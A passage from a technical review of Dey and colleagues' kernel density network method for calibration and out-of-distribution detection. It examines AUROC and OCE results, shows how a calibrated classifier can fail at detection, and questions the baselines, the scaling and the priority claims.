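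With isotonic regression, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 rises from 0.88 to 0.96, although an increasing correction of confidence would change the AUROC only if it created ties. Isotonic regression tends to create ties. It also usually corrects each class separately and then rescales the results to sum to one, which can change how the inputs rank by confidence. Either could explain the rise, but the paper does not discuss it.

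### Whether a calibrated classifier can also detect

A well-calibrated model can still fail at detection. The classifier that always returns the class priors has an ECE and an OCE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5. Dey and colleagues claim that their method subsumes detection because "a well-calibrated model can perform detection", which is not true in general. They are right that a detector may be badly calibrated, and they argue that calibration is harder than detection in the way that regression is harder than classification.

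The problem also affects informative classifiers when some ordinary inputs are ambiguous. In Gaussian XOR, for example, both classes are equally likely halfway between two neighbouring clouds, so the correct confidence there is 0.5. The density at these points is about a quarter of its value at the centre of a cloud, so they are not out of distribution. But 0.5 is also the target for every OOD point, so confidence cannot distinguish the ambiguous points from OOD ones.

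We can calculate the effect for an ideal classifier with equally common classes. Suppose a share a of ordinary inputs is completely ambiguous, so that their posterior equals the prior, and the classifier is more confident about all the others. It returns the prior on every OOD input. The ambiguous inputs tie with the OOD inputs and the rest rank above them, which gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=1-\frac a2$$

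If a tenth of the ordinary inputs are ambiguous and all the OOD inputs have the same confidence as those, the AUROC is high, at 0.95, but the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate is 1. Any threshold that accepts 95% of the ordinary inputs must accept some of the ambiguous ones, so it also accepts every OOD input.

#### Unequal classes can make detection worse than guessing

With unequal classes, some ordinary inputs can have a lower confidence than the target for OOD inputs. In the hospital where 95% of scans are healthy, suppose 60% of scans carry an 8% chance of disease and the other 40% carry a 0.5% chance, which gives 5% overall. A classifier that reports these chances correctly has a confidence of 0.92 on the first group and 0.995 on the second. On random pixels it returns the prior, with a confidence of 0.95.

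This classifier is perfectly calibrated by both measures, but it ranks only 40% of ordinary scans above the random-pixel images, so its AUROC is 0.4. If the hospital used low confidence as a warning sign, it would flag the other 60% of ordinary scans before any of the random-pixel images.

The hospital could instead flag outputs that are very close to the prior, since the classifier outputs exactly 0.95 and 0.05 on random pixels and never on a real scan. That score would not work for the ambiguous points in Gaussian XOR, because their class probabilities are the same as the target for OOD points. To separate the two, a system needs information that the class probabilities leave out, such as how common the input is. A KDN estimates densities before it computes probabilities, so it could use those densities for detection even where its confidence is the same for both.

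In practice, calibration and detection often improve together. Only about 2% of the points in Gaussian XOR have a true confidence below 0.6, and CIFAR-10 photographs are rarely ambiguous to a network that is right 98% of the time. The KDN's AUROC is at least 0.95 in all nine tests with photographs. These results fit the weaker claim that a well-calibrated classifier usually detects OOD inputs well when its classes are equally common and easy to tell apart.

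### How much weight the results can bear

All of these OCE values come from the group that proposed both the measure and the method with the best scores. This is normal for a new measure, but nobody with a competing method took part in choosing the test sets or in the tuning. A search for the journal reviewers' comments found only copies of the paper.

Some of the competing methods performed suspiciously badly. When trained on SVHN, the two focal losses were only about 60% accurate, while every other method was about 93% accurate. Their training probably failed, so little can be learned from their OCE and AUROC in that setting. ACET raised the OCE on unfamiliar photographs in every test. With CIFAR-100 training, for example, the OCE on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.23 to 0.62. By contrast, in Hein and colleagues' own experiments with a different network, even the simpler method of training on ordinary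 noise greatly reduced confidence on SVHN.

Dey and colleagues acknowledge that ACET and ODIN often do worse than the uncorrected classifier, and say that both depend heavily on the network, the test images and the outliers used in training. This explanation is plausible, and it means that the methods could rank differently on a network other than the fine-tuned transformer used in the comparison.

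The KDN matches or beats outlier exposure in all nine tests, even though outlier exposure learns from a large collection of outside images and the KDN uses none. The KDN also needs less computation, training in a few minutes on a laptop CPU.

The transformer's pretraining on ImageNet helps every method, but it may help the KDN most. ImageNet contains many kinds of animals and vehicles, so the transformer has probably learned features that distinguish CIFAR-100's objects from CIFAR-10's. The KDN depends on such features because it lowers confidence only when an image's features lie far from those of the training images. With the weaker ResNet-50 in the earlier version, the KDN reduced the OCE on CIFAR-100 by a third, from 0.30 to 0.20, compared with about three quarters with the transformer.

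The experiments also do not cover larger problems. The image collections have at most 100 classes, and Dey and colleagues did not test on ImageNet because their current implementation would need too much computing and storage. The method compares every pair of training examples and stores a centre, a spread and class counts for each region that contains training data. In large networks, almost every example has its own region. With a million examples, 1,000 features and 1,000 classes, the method would make 10¹² comparisons and store about three billion numbers. Dey and colleagues suggest merging neighbouring regions, but have not tested how this affects calibration.

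Their claim to be first is also too strong. They write that, to their knowledge, only Meinke and colleagues had explicitly addressed calibration on OOD inputs, and that this earlier work did not consider ordinary inputs. But Kong and colleagues had already trained language models for calibration on both kinds of input in 2020, although with a uniform target.

The doubtful SVHN row would be the easiest of these problems to resolve. Dey and colleagues have published their code, so another group could fine-tune the transformer on CIFAR-10 with five seeds and compute its OCE on SVHN. An uncorrected value near 0.44 would confirm that the printed row belongs to ResNet-50.
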